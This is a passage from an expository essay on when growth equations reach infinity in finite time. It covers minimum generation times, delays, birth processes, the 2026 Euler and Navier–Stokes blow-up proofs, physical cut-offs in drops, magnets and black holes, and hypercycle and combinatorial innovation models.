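To produce a singular date, speeds must rise faster than in a straight line, but only slightly faster, so repeated doubling is far more than is needed. The machines in the n² row even finish sooner than those that double, because they are faster from the second machine to the sixth, when most of the time passes.

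### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

All the finite totals in the table depend on design times that approach zero. Suppose that computing speed doubles with each design, as in the last row, but that no design can take less than three months. The first four designs take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. At year 4, which was the singular date without this limit, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises 16-fold every year. This growth is exponential, so there is no singular date. By year 10 computers are about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

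Any minimum generation time has this effect, because a loop that takes at least three months per turn can't complete more turns in the same period than one that always takes exactly three months. Once the loop reaches that minimum, x grows exponentially if each turn multiplies it by the same factor, or linearly if each turn adds the same amount.

If the gains themselves keep growing, the doubling time can keep shrinking towards zero after the generation time has stopped shrinking. In the yearly-step example, the average doubling time during a year (the year divided by the number of doublings in it) is about 14 years at the start, three and a half months in the 25th year and three and a half days in the 30th. Each late year contains about twice as many doublings as the year before, but each takes half as long on average, so together they still take a year. Someone who saw only the doubling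 times might wrongly expect a singular date very soon.

Doubling time combines two quantities that are separate in Ord's theorem: how long a turn takes (the generation time) and how much it adds. A loop that doubles x every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples x every two seconds. Doubling time is therefore a useful measure of how fast something is growing, and if it shrinks to zero, growth is super-exponential. But only the generation time determines whether infinitely many turns fit in before a finite date.

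In continuous equations, super-exponential growth stays finite at every date only under a narrow range of rules around x·ln x. If generation time has a lower limit, all super-exponential growth stays finite at every date. Ord thinks such a limit is very likely in AI development, where every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

### Delays without steps

A loop can also be slow without moving in jumps. Modellers can represent this with a delayed differential equation, in which the present speed of growth depends on the size of x at some earlier time:

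dx/dt = f(x at time t − T)

Here T is the delay, which corresponds to the generation time. If the delay in the worked case is 20 years and x had been 1 for a long time before the start, growth during the first 20 years depends only on that old value of 1. So x rises in a straight line to 2 at year 20, when the version without a delay becomes infinite. With the delay, x is about 4.3 at year 40 and 13.3 at year 60.

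A fixed delay rules out a singular date for much the same reason as fixed steps do. With a 20-year delay, the speed of growth during any 20-year period depends only on values from the previous 20 years. If those values were finite, the speed is finite throughout the period, and so is x at the end of it. The same argument then applies to each later period. A singular date becomes possible if the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough as the date approaches.

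If part of the growth responds to the present value of x and is strong enough to make x diverge on its own, a delay elsewhere in the system does not prevent the divergence.

### Whole individuals and random births

The claim that nothing discrete can diverge is broader than the results on fixed steps, though they may seem to support it. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto argue along these lines in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025). They fit hyperbolic curves to world population and other series, but attribute the singular dates to the continuous approximation of "inherently discrete models". The discrete versions have no singular date, and in their view these are usually closer to how real systems behave.

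"Discrete" can mean that time moves in fixed steps, as in the equations that Bellina and colleagues use, or that the quantity is a whole number. A population is discrete only in the second sense, because it is always a whole number but a birth can happen at any moment.

The standard model of such a population is a birth process, in which births occur at random at an average rate that depends on the number of individuals, n. Suppose the rate is 0.05·n² births a year, the whole-number version of the worked case. The average wait for the next birth is 20 years with one individual, 5 years with two, 2.2 years with three and 1.25 years with four. All the average waits add up to about 33 years, so the population goes through infinitely many births in a finite time, which mathematicians call an explosion.

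According to the Feller–Lundberg condition, a birth process explodes if the sum of 1/rate over all population sizes is finite, and never explodes if that sum is infinite. With a rate of 0.05·n, the average waits are 20 years, 10 years, 6.7 years and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the population is finite at every date. The condition resembles Ord's theorem, but with random waiting times and a gain that is always exactly one individual per birth.

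Counting in whole numbers affects the timing when the population is small. Starting from one individual, the population becomes infinite after about 33 years on average, compared with 20 in the continuous equation, and chance typically shifts this by about 20 years either way. Starting from 100 individuals, both versions take about 73 days, and chance typically shifts the time by about four days.

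Deaths do not always prevent an explosion either. *Explosion and implosion of birth-and-death continuous-time random walks* (Pilipenko and Tkachenko, 2025) studies counts that can fall as well as rise, and that always rise again after reaching zero. If 60 per cent of events are births at every size above zero, the count visits each size five times on average. These repeat visits lengthen the total time but cannot make a finite total infinite, so the sum of 1/rate still determines whether an explosion occurs. If births and deaths are equally likely, the count keeps returning to low values and never explodes, however short the waits become.

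Their results also cover waiting times that don't follow the standard random pattern, including some where very long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite. The count can still explode in these cases, but events have to speed up more sharply as it rises. In one such case, the count explodes if events speed up in proportion to n³, but not n². An explosion always requires the waits to shrink towards zero as the count rises, so it can't happen if every wait has the same minimum length.

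For a real population, the relevant minimum is the length of a generation, because the gap between one birth and the next can be tiny. In a population of billions, several children are born every second, but none becomes a parent within a second. Suppose nobody affects the birth rate before the age of 15. Then all births in the next 15 years depend on people who are already alive. There are finitely many of them, and each can have only finitely many children, so the population will still be finite 15 years from now. The same holds for the 15 years after that.

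Bellina and colleagues are therefore right about equations with fixed time steps, but a system made of whole units can still diverge. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modelled a growing collection of items in which new ones arise from combinations of old ones. The items are whole units that appear and disappear at random times, yet the model still has a time to explosion, for which they derived the exact average and variance.

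*The TAP equation* (2022) studies the fixed-step version of this idea and, contrary to Bellina and colleagues, treats the absence of a singular date as an artefact of dividing time into steps. Either view could be right for a particular system, depending on what the step represents. If the modeller chose one-year steps only because the data are yearly, and new items can form combinations immediately, the steps hide a real feature of the process. If a new item needs a year before anyone can combine it with others, the continuous equation produces a singular date because it omits that delay.

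## Has any physical system reached the infinity its equations predict?

No one has ever measured an infinite quantity in a physical system, but some of the best-tested equations in physics have solutions that become infinite. Experiments show how closely real systems follow these solutions. In 2026, AI systems and mathematicians proved that solutions to the standard equations of fluid flow can blow up, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years.

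### The equations of fluid flow

The Euler equations, which Leonhard Euler presented in 1755, apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid. A parcel accelerates when the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure in front, or when an outside force such as stirring pushes it. The equations treat the fluid as incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction makes it stretch in another. The Navier–Stokes equations, from the nineteenth century, add viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. Viscosity smooths sharp differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels.

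Both sets of equations contain a feedback loop, because a moving fluid carries its own motion along with it. The loop is easiest to see in the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. When a flow stretches a spinning column of fluid, the column gets thinner and spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. The stretching comes from differences in velocity, which are typically about as strong as the vorticity. Vorticity could therefore grow at a rate proportional to its own square, as in the r = 2 rule, and become infinite at a finite date.

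This is only a rough guide, because the stretching at any point depends on the whole flow and may be too weak or act in the wrong direction. A two-dimensional flow has no such stretching, so without viscosity or outside forces its maximum vorticity stays constant, and a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever.

A theorem by Beale, Kato and Majda limits how slowly vorticity can grow in a three-dimensional Euler blow-up. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, use it in this form: a flow stays smooth through a given time if the integral of its maximum vorticity up to that time is finite. The integral of the hyperbola 1/(t* − t) up to t* is infinite, while that of 1/√(t* − t) is finite. So if the maximum vorticity diverges as a power of the remaining time, it must grow at least hyperbolically.

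### A vortex that shrinks and speeds up

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The proof settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Two of the four versions in the problem's official statement allow an outside force.

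The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a limited region. Its top speed passes every finite value as time approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit. The result holds for every viscosity above zero, so making the fluid thicker does not rule out a singularity.

Any motion satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if the outside force can be chosen freely, because one can calculate the force that would produce it. One could therefore choose a force to produce an infinite speed, but for most flows that blow up, that force would also become infinite. The difficulty was to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, several terms in the equations become infinite but cancel one another, and the outside force only has to supply the smooth remainder.

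OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes the flow as a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inwards and speeds up as it nears the axis, because it carries its angular momentum to a smaller radius. Viscosity carries some of that momentum outwards, but the inflow replaces it. The fluid cannot accumulate at the axis, so it flows away along it, both upwards and downwards, which makes room for more to spiral in.

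The core keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, though it becomes more slender because its height shrinks a little more slowly than its radius. The radius is proportional to the square root of the time remaining, and the top speed grows very slightly faster than 1 divided by that square root. When the remaining time falls to a hundredth, the radius falls to a tenth and the speed rises about tenfold. Each litre of the core then holds about 100 times as much kinetic energy, but the core has only about a thousandth of its former volume, so its total energy falls to roughly a tenth. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy does not.

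A shrinking vortex alone would require an outside force that becomes infinite, because momentum does not balance where the vortex's core meets the calmer fluid around it. OpenAI's solution adds rings of small, rapidly alternating pulses in that region. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid then amplifies the pulse until viscosity damps it. While they last, the pulses carry momentum between the layers and almost exactly correct the imbalance. They have to become smaller and shorter-lived as the time of the singularity approaches.

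### Infinite spin at a finite speed

In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu published a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's agents had found a proof in September, but people can read this one, and Lean has also checked it. The flow starts out smooth, and at the time of blow-up its vorticity becomes infinite at a single point. The velocity stays bounded everywhere, and the flow stays smooth at every other point.

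A fluid's spin, or vorticity, can become infinite while its speed stays finite, because vorticity depends on how sharply the velocity changes over a distance. Suppose a flow contains an endless series of ripples. The first has a speed of 1/2 metre per second and a width of 1/10 metre, and each one after it has half the speed and a tenth of the width of the one before. The speeds add up to 1 metre per second, but the ratio of speed to width is multiplied by five with each ripple, so it grows without limit.

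The Euler solution also uses ever finer ripples. The general strategy comes from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who used it for flows with an outside force. Terence Tao outlines it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). The strategy is to start with a smooth flow, add a much finer ripple that emerges close to the time of the singularity, and repeat the process with the result. Alpöge and colleagues removed the force by choosing the starting velocity so that each new ripple grows by itself. Each ripple begins very small, inside layers of fluid that slide past one another. The sliding turns and amplifies the ripple until its own velocity differences are large enough to amplify the next one.

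The periods of growth get shorter, and their total length is finite. Infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the vorticity gained in them has no upper limit, which resembles Ord's two conditions for a loop that runs in steps. This is possible because the equations contain no smallest distance. In a liquid made of molecules, the ripples in the example would shrink from a tenth of a metre to a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) by the ninth set, and a tenth set could not form.

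On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, even though viscosity resists the motion. Many mathematicians cared about this case most. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the approach. A computer first constructs an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller sizes, and a mathematical argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

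This published proof still has a gap. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the Lean version assumes a certain numerically computed flow exists, and that the pair had not released the data that establish this. The data were still missing some days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The results for Navier–Stokes with a force and for Euler without a force do not depend on these data.

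### A predicted date that passed

Before these proofs, researchers looked for fluid singularities in simulations. In 1993 the fluid dynamicist Robert Kerr used the Euler equations to simulate two neighbouring vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions. The vorticity's growth suggested a singularity at time 18.7 in the simulation's units. Thomas Hou and Ruo Li later simulated the same flow at higher resolution, up to time 19. Alpöge and colleagues recount that the maximum vorticity was still finite and had grown no faster than a double exponential, the kind of growth that the rule x·ln x produces.

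Hou and Li's computation does not rule out that this flow diverges later. It is consistent with the 2026 proof, which concerns a different starting flow. Solutions of the same equations can blow up from one starting state and stay smooth from another, so an extrapolated date for a singularity can be wrong even when the equations allow one.

### Why water does not do this

The Euler and Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous and infinitely divisible. Water, however, consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres across. Below that size, a velocity "at each point" has no meaning, and one would have to track individual molecules. Molecules are one example of a cut-off, an effect that an equation leaves out but that becomes dominant near the singular date and keeps the real quantity finite. Viscosity, which the Euler equations leave out, is another. In water, it would smooth out fine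 ripples long before they reached molecular size.

The table roughly estimates when the other cut-offs would stop OpenAI's vortex in water. The vortex's radius times its speed stays close to a multiple of the viscosity, and that multiple changes very slowly. The table assumes the multiple is 1 and uses the viscosity of water at room temperature.

| Time left | Radius of the core | Speed | What the equations leave out |
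|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 millimetre | 1 millimetre per second | nothing important |
| 1 millionth of a second | 1 micrometre | 1 metre per second | nothing important |
| 10 billionths of a second | 100 nanometres | 10 metres per second | pressure near the axis drops by about one atmosphere, so the water may turn to vapour |
| 1 trillionth of a second | 1 nanometre | 1,000 metres per second | the core is about seven molecules across, and its speed is close to that of sound |

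Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Water flowing near that speed compresses noticeably, which the equations do not allow. Friction also eventually turns the motion into heat, and water moving at 1,000 metres per second has enough energy to warm itself by about 120 degrees Celsius. With a larger multiple, the water would reach these high speeds while the core was still wider. So even a perfectly prepared vortex could follow the equations only while its radius shrank by a factor of about a million, and perhaps less.

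A real flow would probably leave the solution much sooner, because small disturbances push it away from the exact motion it requires. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine (2026) before the proofs appeared that many people believed in such singularities but thought "that they are unstable, so we never see them". Little has changed for engineers and weather forecasters, because the result does not affect the situations in which people use the equations in practice, as Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*

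### A drop breaking off

The equations of fluid flow also predict a singularity at a dripping tap. As a drop falls, a neck of water connects it to the tap. Surface tension squeezes the neck with a pressure roughly equal to the surface tension divided by the neck's radius. This drives water out, which thins the neck and raises the pressure further. In the equations, the radius reaches zero in a finite time, and the pressure and the speed of the escaping water become infinite.

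For water, the neck's radius shrinks as the two-thirds power of the time left before it breaks. A thousandth of a second before the break, the radius is about 0.3 millimetres and the pressure is about 1/400 of an atmosphere. At a millionth of a second, they are about 3 micrometres and a quarter of an atmosphere, and at a billionth, about 30 nanometres and 25 atmospheres. The size of the tap hardly matters by then, because the last stage of thinning depends only on the liquid.

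At a radius of around 10 nanometres, viscosity becomes important and the neck starts to thin at a steady speed. Jens Eggers worked out this stage in 1993. Viscosity changes the growth law but does not prevent the singularity here, because the radius still reaches zero in a finite time.

The random motion of molecules sets the cut-off. In 2000, Michael Moseler and Uzi Landman simulated jets of liquid propane a few nanometres wide, molecule by molecule. The necks of the jets broke as two short cones, tip to tip, instead of the long thin threads that the ordinary equations predict. Experiments have come close to this scale. In 2004, Justin Burton and colleagues tracked a thinning neck of mercury down to nanometre sizes by measuring its electrical resistance.

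The drop does break at about the time the equations give for the singularity. They are wrong only about the infinite pressure, since the last few molecules separate at a very high but finite pressure. After the break, the same equations apply again to each of the two pieces of liquid.

A real system can therefore follow an equation over many powers of ten and still depart from it before the infinity. A thinning neck of water follows its equations from about a millimetre down to a few nanometres, so the singularity is a very good guide to its behaviour even though nothing becomes infinite. This doesn't show how far growing populations or technologies follow their curves, and they could depart from them much earlier.

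### Phase transitions in a finite sample

In a phase transition, the quantity that drives the change is usually temperature instead of time. Iron loses its permanent magnetism at about 770 degrees Celsius. Just above that temperature, a very weak magnetic field can magnetise it strongly, and in the standard theory this response becomes infinitely strong at the transition. This happens because the atoms line up with one another over increasingly long distances as the iron cools towards the transition. The typical distance, called the correlation length, also becomes infinite in the theory.

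The sample's size sets the cut-off, because atoms can't line up over a distance greater than the piece of iron itself. A mathematical argument leads to the same conclusion. In simple models of a magnet, physicists calculate every property from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of the atoms. A finite number of atoms has a finite number of arrangements, and each term changes smoothly with temperature, so the result does too. A true infinity appears only when the number of atoms goes to infinity.

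How much difference this makes depends on the quantity. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved a two-dimensional model of a magnet and found that the heat capacity per atom, the heat needed per atom to warm the magnet by one degree, becomes infinite at the transition. In 1969 Arthur Ferdinand and Michael Fisher calculated the peak for finite squares of atoms. In the model's natural units, it is about 2.5 for a square 100 atoms wide and only about 9.3 for one 100 million atoms wide. The infinity is mathematically real, but the peak grows so slowly with the size of the square that no sample could come anywhere near it.

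The cut-off is otherwise almost undetectable. In a perfect piece of iron one centimetre wide, the sample's finite size would blur the transition over only about a hundred-millionth of a degree. Impurities and uneven heating blur it far more in real samples. Physicists therefore treat an infinite sample as an excellent approximation of a real one.

John Lipa and colleagues studied the approach to such a point in liquid helium, which becomes a frictionless "superfluid" at about 2.17 degrees above absolute zero. On Earth, the liquid's weight raises the pressure at the bottom of the container, so the transition happens at slightly different temperatures at different depths. To avoid this, they flew the experiment on the Space Shuttle in 1992 and measured the heat capacity to within a few billionths of a degree of the transition.

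Theory predicts that the peak in helium's heat capacity has a finite height, but that its slope and the correlation length become infinite at the transition. The measurements agreed with the theory over many powers of ten in the distance from the transition. In a later flight, the group confined helium to gaps 57 micrometres wide. The peak was visibly rounded, as the theory of finite samples predicts.

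### Gravitational collapse

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, contains the best-known singularity in physics. In 1939, Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated what happens to a ball of matter that has no pressure to hold it up. Every part falls inwards, and the density becomes infinite after a finite time, as measured by a clock falling with the matter. For a ball with the average density of the Sun, the collapse takes about half an hour. Near the end, the density grows in inverse proportion to the square of the time remaining.

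In many stars, pressure stops the collapse before the density becomes infinite. Old stars similar to the Sun end as white dwarfs, where the pressure comes from electrons that resist being packed together. Heavier remains can collapse further and become neutron stars, which are as dense as an atomic nucleus or several times denser. But each kind of pressure can support only a limited mass. For neutron stars, the limit is between about two and three times the mass of the Sun, and physicists know of no pressure that could stop the collapse above it.

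Oppenheimer and Snyder's ball was perfectly round, and for decades some physicists suspected that the infinity came from this symmetry. In a less regular collapse, the matter might miss the centre and fly apart again. In 1965, Roger Penrose proved, without assuming symmetry, that at least one light ray must end after a finite stretch of its path. He assumed that matter never has negative energy density (in a suitable sense) and that gravity has become strong enough to make even outgoing light converge. He also made an assumption about the overall shape of space and time. In 1970, Stephen Hawking and Penrose extended the argument to more general conditions, including the early universe.

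Most physicists take this as a sign that general relativity no longer applies. The theory leaves out quantum effects, which should dominate at a density of about 5 × 10^96 kilograms per cubic metre, more than 10^79 times that of an atomic nucleus. In the simple collapse, matter reaches this density about 10^−44 seconds before the predicted singularity. Quantum fields can also have negative energy density, so one of Penrose's assumptions may fail where the singularity would form. In some proposed theories of quantum gravity, the collapse stops near that density and turns into an expansion, but no experiment has tested these theories.

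Observations can't show how far matter inside a black hole follows the equations, because no signal from inside reaches the outside. Gravitational waves from merging black holes agree with general relativity, but they test only the region outside the horizon. Inside, physicists have to extrapolate the theory over dozens of powers of ten in density. By contrast, experimenters have followed the neck of a drop nearly all the way to its cut-off.

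Roy Kerr, who in 1963 solved the equations of general relativity for a rotating black hole, disputes that the theory predicts an infinity. In a 2023 paper he pointed out that Penrose's theorem is about light rays that end, and that no one has proved they end at a place where anything becomes infinite. He gave examples from his own solution of light rays that have a finite length, as the theorem requires, but only draw closer and closer to a horizon. He argued that a real rotating star could collapse into a black hole with no singularity inside it.

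Kerr is right that a path ending is different from a quantity becoming infinite, though specialists already made this distinction. His examples show that the theorem alone does not establish infinite density, but not that a real collapse avoids it, because he did not calculate a star's complete collapse in which no singularity forms.

In 1990, Eric Poisson and Werner Israel also found evidence against relying on the inner part of his solution. They calculated that radiation falling into a black hole would make the curvature of space and time grow without limit at its inner horizon. The dispute leaves gravitational collapse less settled than the other cases. Physicists know that the equations for drops and ideal magnets reach infinity, and they have a good idea of what stops the real systems, but they are still working out what the equations predict inside a rotating black hole.

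## Which models of evolution diverge, and why?

Whether a model of evolution diverges depends largely on what it assumes about how new molecules, species or inventions arise. The equations for fluids and gravity, by contrast, follow from well-tested laws of physics. The simplest models of evolution describe molecules that copy themselves.

### Molecules that help one another copy

If a molecule copies itself without help and has plenty of raw material, every copy makes further copies at the same rate, so the number of molecules grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential only if the copies also speed up the copying.

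In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1978) developed a model of this kind for the origin of life. Early copying was probably so inaccurate that molecules longer than about 100 units would have lost their information to errors, and 100 units is probably too short to encode better copying machinery. Several short molecules could hold more information between them, but if they competed for material, the fastest copier would displace the others. In a hypercycle, the molecules form a ring in which each one copies itself and helps the next to do the same.

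Copying then requires two molecules to meet, the original and its helper. Doubling both concentrations makes such meetings four times as frequent. If all members of the ring are equally common and equally helpful, the concentration x of each follows dx/dt = k·x². With unlimited material, all the concentrations become infinite at the same time, t* = 1/(k·x0), where x0 is the starting concentration of each member.

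*On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation* is a 2013 commentary on a common confusion between hypercycles and sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. In such a set, a new molecule needs only a catalyst and raw material, not an original to copy, so growth is only exponential and does not reach infinity in a finite time.

Replicators in a closed vessel run out of material. In *Early Replicons*, Schuster and Stadler (2007) compare an ordinary replicator with a second-order one, whose growth depends on the square of its concentration. Both start with 0.1 per cent of the material, and their speeds are set so that both have converted half of it at about the same time. Their equations give the following times, in arbitrary units.

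| Share of the material converted | Ordinary replicator | Second-order replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 6.21 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 6.84 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 6.91 |
| 99% | 11.5 | 6.95 |

With unlimited material, the amount of the second-order replicator would become infinite at time 6.88. In the vessel, the replicator has converted only about 18 per cent of the material by then, but it uses up nearly all the rest almost immediately afterwards. The time of the singularity is therefore an accurate estimate of when the material runs out, even though the amount of replicator never becomes infinite.

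Chemists can also keep a reaction going by adding fresh material and draining the mixture just fast enough to hold the total amount of replicators constant. No concentration can then become infinite, and only the replicators' shares can change. Among ordinary replicators, the one that copies itself fastest eventually makes up nearly all of the total, however rare it is at the start.

Among second-order replicators that help their own kind, the outcome also depends on the starting amounts. Suppose type A copies itself twice as fast as type B when the two are equally common. A's share rises towards 100 per cent only if it starts above one third. Below that, A meets too few of its own kind and B takes over. The winner is the type that would have reached its singularity first if the total had been free to grow.

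Whole hypercycles compete in a similar way, so a better one that starts from a few molecules can rarely displace an established one. This is one proposed explanation for why living things share a single genetic code.

### What replicating molecules do in experiments

The best evidence for hyperbolic growth comes from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genetic material, RNA, encodes an enzyme that copies it, so more RNA leads to more enzyme, which copies the RNA faster. In *The hypercycle*, Eigen, Biebricher and colleagues (1991) studied this loop during an infection.

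In *Proving the hypercycle system*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997, Eigen says that the virus's RNA grows hyperbolically for the first ten to twelve minutes. By then the virus has made enough coat protein to shut down production of the enzyme. Once every enzyme molecule is in use, RNA accumulates at a constant rate. Eigen considered the hypercycle proven, though he added that the growth "can't of course go to infinite".

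This hypercycle contains only one kind of RNA and its enzyme, and it relies on the bacterium to make the protein. It is much simpler than the ring of different replicators that Eigen and Schuster proposed for early life. In 2012, researchers demonstrated a network of RNA fragments that helped one another to assemble but not to replicate, so it was not a hypercycle.

In a test tube with a fixed supply of the Qβ enzyme, there is no feedback through the enzyme. Schuster and Stadler describe how the RNA grows exponentially while there is spare enzyme, then linearly once all the enzyme is in use, and finally levels off as the finished RNA blocks the enzyme.

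Replicators that work without enzymes often grow more slowly than exponentially. Typically, one molecule acts as a template, holding two smaller pieces side by side until they join into a copy. The copy then tends to stick to the template, and neither can act as a template while they are paired. When most of the molecules are in pairs, the number of free molecules is proportional to the square root of the total, so growth follows the power law with r = 1/2.

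Chemists can measure r by starting several mixtures with different amounts of template and comparing their initial rates of copying. According to the review *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, r is 1/2 in many systems where the product inhibits further copying.

Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism*, overcame this obstacle. Their molecules stack into fibres that grow at the ends. Gentle agitation breaks the fibres, and every break creates new ends, so the number of growing ends keeps pace with the amount of material. This produced exponential growth, which most synthetic replicators do not achieve.

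The exponent also affects which molecules survive. With r = 1/2, rare types multiply faster per molecule than common ones, so none disappears. The review *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes this as a way early life may have kept its diversity.

A replicator's growth exponent can change as it becomes more common. In Schuster and Stadler's equations for templates that stick together, growth is close to exponential in a dilute mixture and follows the square-root law in a concentrated one. The virus and the test-tube RNA also slow down as they accumulate. An exponent measured at low concentration can therefore greatly overstate later growth.

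### Combining what already exists

Models of technology often assume that new things come from combining old ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. The TAP equation, named after his "theory of the adjacent possible", counts the combinations available at each step and assumes that some fraction succeed.

With M items there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations, because each item is either in or out and the empty combination does not count. Ten items give 1,023. *The TAP equation* shows how quickly the number of items can grow in fixed steps. If every combination of two or more items produces a new item at every step, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

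Bellina and colleagues derive a continuous version by shrinking the time step to zero. Suppose that nothing is ever lost and that every combination produces new items at the same small rate, c. Then

dM/dt = c·(2^M − 1) ≈ c·2^M

The same method as for the power laws, starting from M0 items at time 0, gives

2^(−M) = 2^(−M0) − c·ln 2·t

The right-hand side reaches zero at the singular date:

t* = 2^(−M0) / (c·ln 2)

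Solving for M gives

M = log₂[1/(c·ln 2·(t* − t))]

This divergence is logarithmic, like that of the e^x rule, and M rises by only one each time the remaining time halves. The speed of growth, dM/dt, is hyperbolic, and Bellina and colleagues fit it to the dates of milestones in evolution and history.

Suppose that at the start there are ten items and a new one appears about every two years. The singular date is then less than three years away. There are only about 20 items one day before it, and still fewer than 40 a tenth of a second before it. Nearly all of the growth to infinity happens in less time than anyone would need to pick up two objects and try them together.

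If only pairs can combine, the number of combinations is M(M − 1)/2, or about M²/2 when M is large. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, compared with about 10^30 combinations of all sizes. The growth equation is then dM/dt ≈ (c/2)·M², the ordinary hyperbolic equation, in which the exponent r is 2. If new items can combine up to three existing ones, r is 3, and so on. If items are only modified one at a time, r is 1 and growth is exponential. Combining pairs is therefore enough to make M infinite at a finite date, provided that every pair remains available and someone is always ready to try it.

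### Difficulty and losses

The assumption that all combinations are equally promising is unrealistic, because a typical combination from a collection of 40 items contains about 20 of them, and people rarely invent anything by joining 20 things at once. *The TAP equation* also considers a version in which each additional item divides the chance of success by a fixed factor. Starting from two items, the explosion comes after 18 steps if the factor is 10, after 144 if it is 100 and after about 1,400 if it is 1,000. The penalty delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, because the weighted number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of items.

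Items can also disappear, as when species die out or tools fall out of use. In the following runs from the same paper, the collection starts with two items, each combination has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a run counts as an explosion if the collection passes 10 billion items.

| Share of items lost per step | Steps until the explosion |
|---|---|
| none | 85 |
| 0.1% | 94 |
| 0.4% | 167 |
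| 0.49% | 327 |
| 0.4999% | 686 |
| 1% | never |

At a loss of 0.5 per cent, gains and losses balance at the start. The collection shrinks to nothing if the loss is higher, but if it is lower the explosion still happens, and losses could delay it for long only by an improbable coincidence. Losses rise in proportion to M, while gains rise much faster, so any growth soon makes the losses unimportant.

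Steel and colleagues proved a similar result for the version in which events occur randomly in continuous time. If each item has a constant risk of disappearing, the collection is certain either to explode or to die out, and the average time until it does is finite. This holds even when only pairs can combine.

The explosive growth also persists when the process is spread over space. In the *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) model, innovation travels in waves that interfere with one another, and the resulting fluctuations can sustain the production of new items or lead to extinction.

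### When old inventions fall out of use

Ageing differs from a constant rate of loss if inventions go out of date faster as more of them appear. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models this by defining an invention's age as the number of inventions made after it. In the model's first version, the chance that inventors use an invention is proportional to its age raised to the power −γ. With γ = 0, inventors are equally likely to use inventions of any age. With γ = 1/2, they use an invention of age 100 a tenth as often as one of age 1.

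To find the effect on growth, add up the usefulness of all N existing inventions. For γ below 1, the total is proportional to N^(1−γ), so old inventions still count but the useful stock grows more slowly than N. If each new invention combines k old ones, then

dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

This is the power law again, with r = k(1 − γ), so there is a singular date only if r is above 1. For pairs, k is 2, so γ must be below 1/2. Growth is exponential if γ is exactly 1/2, and slower than exponential if γ is higher. For combinations of three, the boundary is γ = 2/3.

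Solé and colleagues' second version uses exponential ageing, in which an invention's usefulness falls by a fixed percentage with each new invention. The useful stock then has an upper limit, because very old inventions contribute almost nothing. The total number of inventions eventually grows linearly, however many go into each combination. They call the expanding mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole".

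The early part of such a curve can be misleading. In their worked example, the number of inventions starts at 5,000 and at first grows almost along a hyperbola that becomes infinite at time 250. At time 213 the number is still within about 11 per cent of the hyperbola. At time 250 it is only about 144,000, and growth then settles to a steady 200,000 new inventions per unit of time.

These results depend on measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions that came after it. If inventions instead go out of use at a fixed percentage per year, ageing works like an ordinary loss. In the worked case with r = 2, losing 4 per cent of the useful inventions a year delays the singular date to about year 40, just as a 4 per cent yearly decay in k does. Losing 6 per cent a year makes the useful stock shrink towards zero. Predicting whether ageing would prevent a singularity therefore requires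 knowing whether newer inventions or the passing years make old ones obsolete. Solé and colleagues did not fit their model to data.

### What the patent record shows

Patents provide a long record of invention. Bellina and colleagues examined US patents from 1800 to 2020 and found that the number grew rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially after that, rather than following a hyperbola.

The US patent office also labels each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. The number of different codes grew linearly until about 1980 and reached about 160,000 by 2020. Bellina and colleagues treat a patent as a combination of codes, so the number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. In their fit, the number of patents doubles with about every 17,000 new codes. Since new codes arrived at a steady pace for most of the period, the number of patents grew exponentially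 over time.

This model has no singular date, even in continuous time, because the additional patents that new codes allow do not make further codes arrive sooner. However, the model assumes that codes arrive steadily and does not explain why. The number of codes also depends partly on how officials choose to classify inventions.

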